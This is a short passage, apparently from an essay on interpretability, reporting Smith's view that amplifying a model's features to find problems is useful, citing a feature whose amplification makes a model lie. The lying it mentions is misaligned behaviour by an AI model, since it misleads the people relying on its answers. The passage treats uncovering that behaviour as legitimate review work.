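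Smith has no such objection to using features to look for particular problems. If amplifying a feature makes a model lie, a reviewer has learned something important about the model, even if nobody can say what all the feature's contexts have in common.
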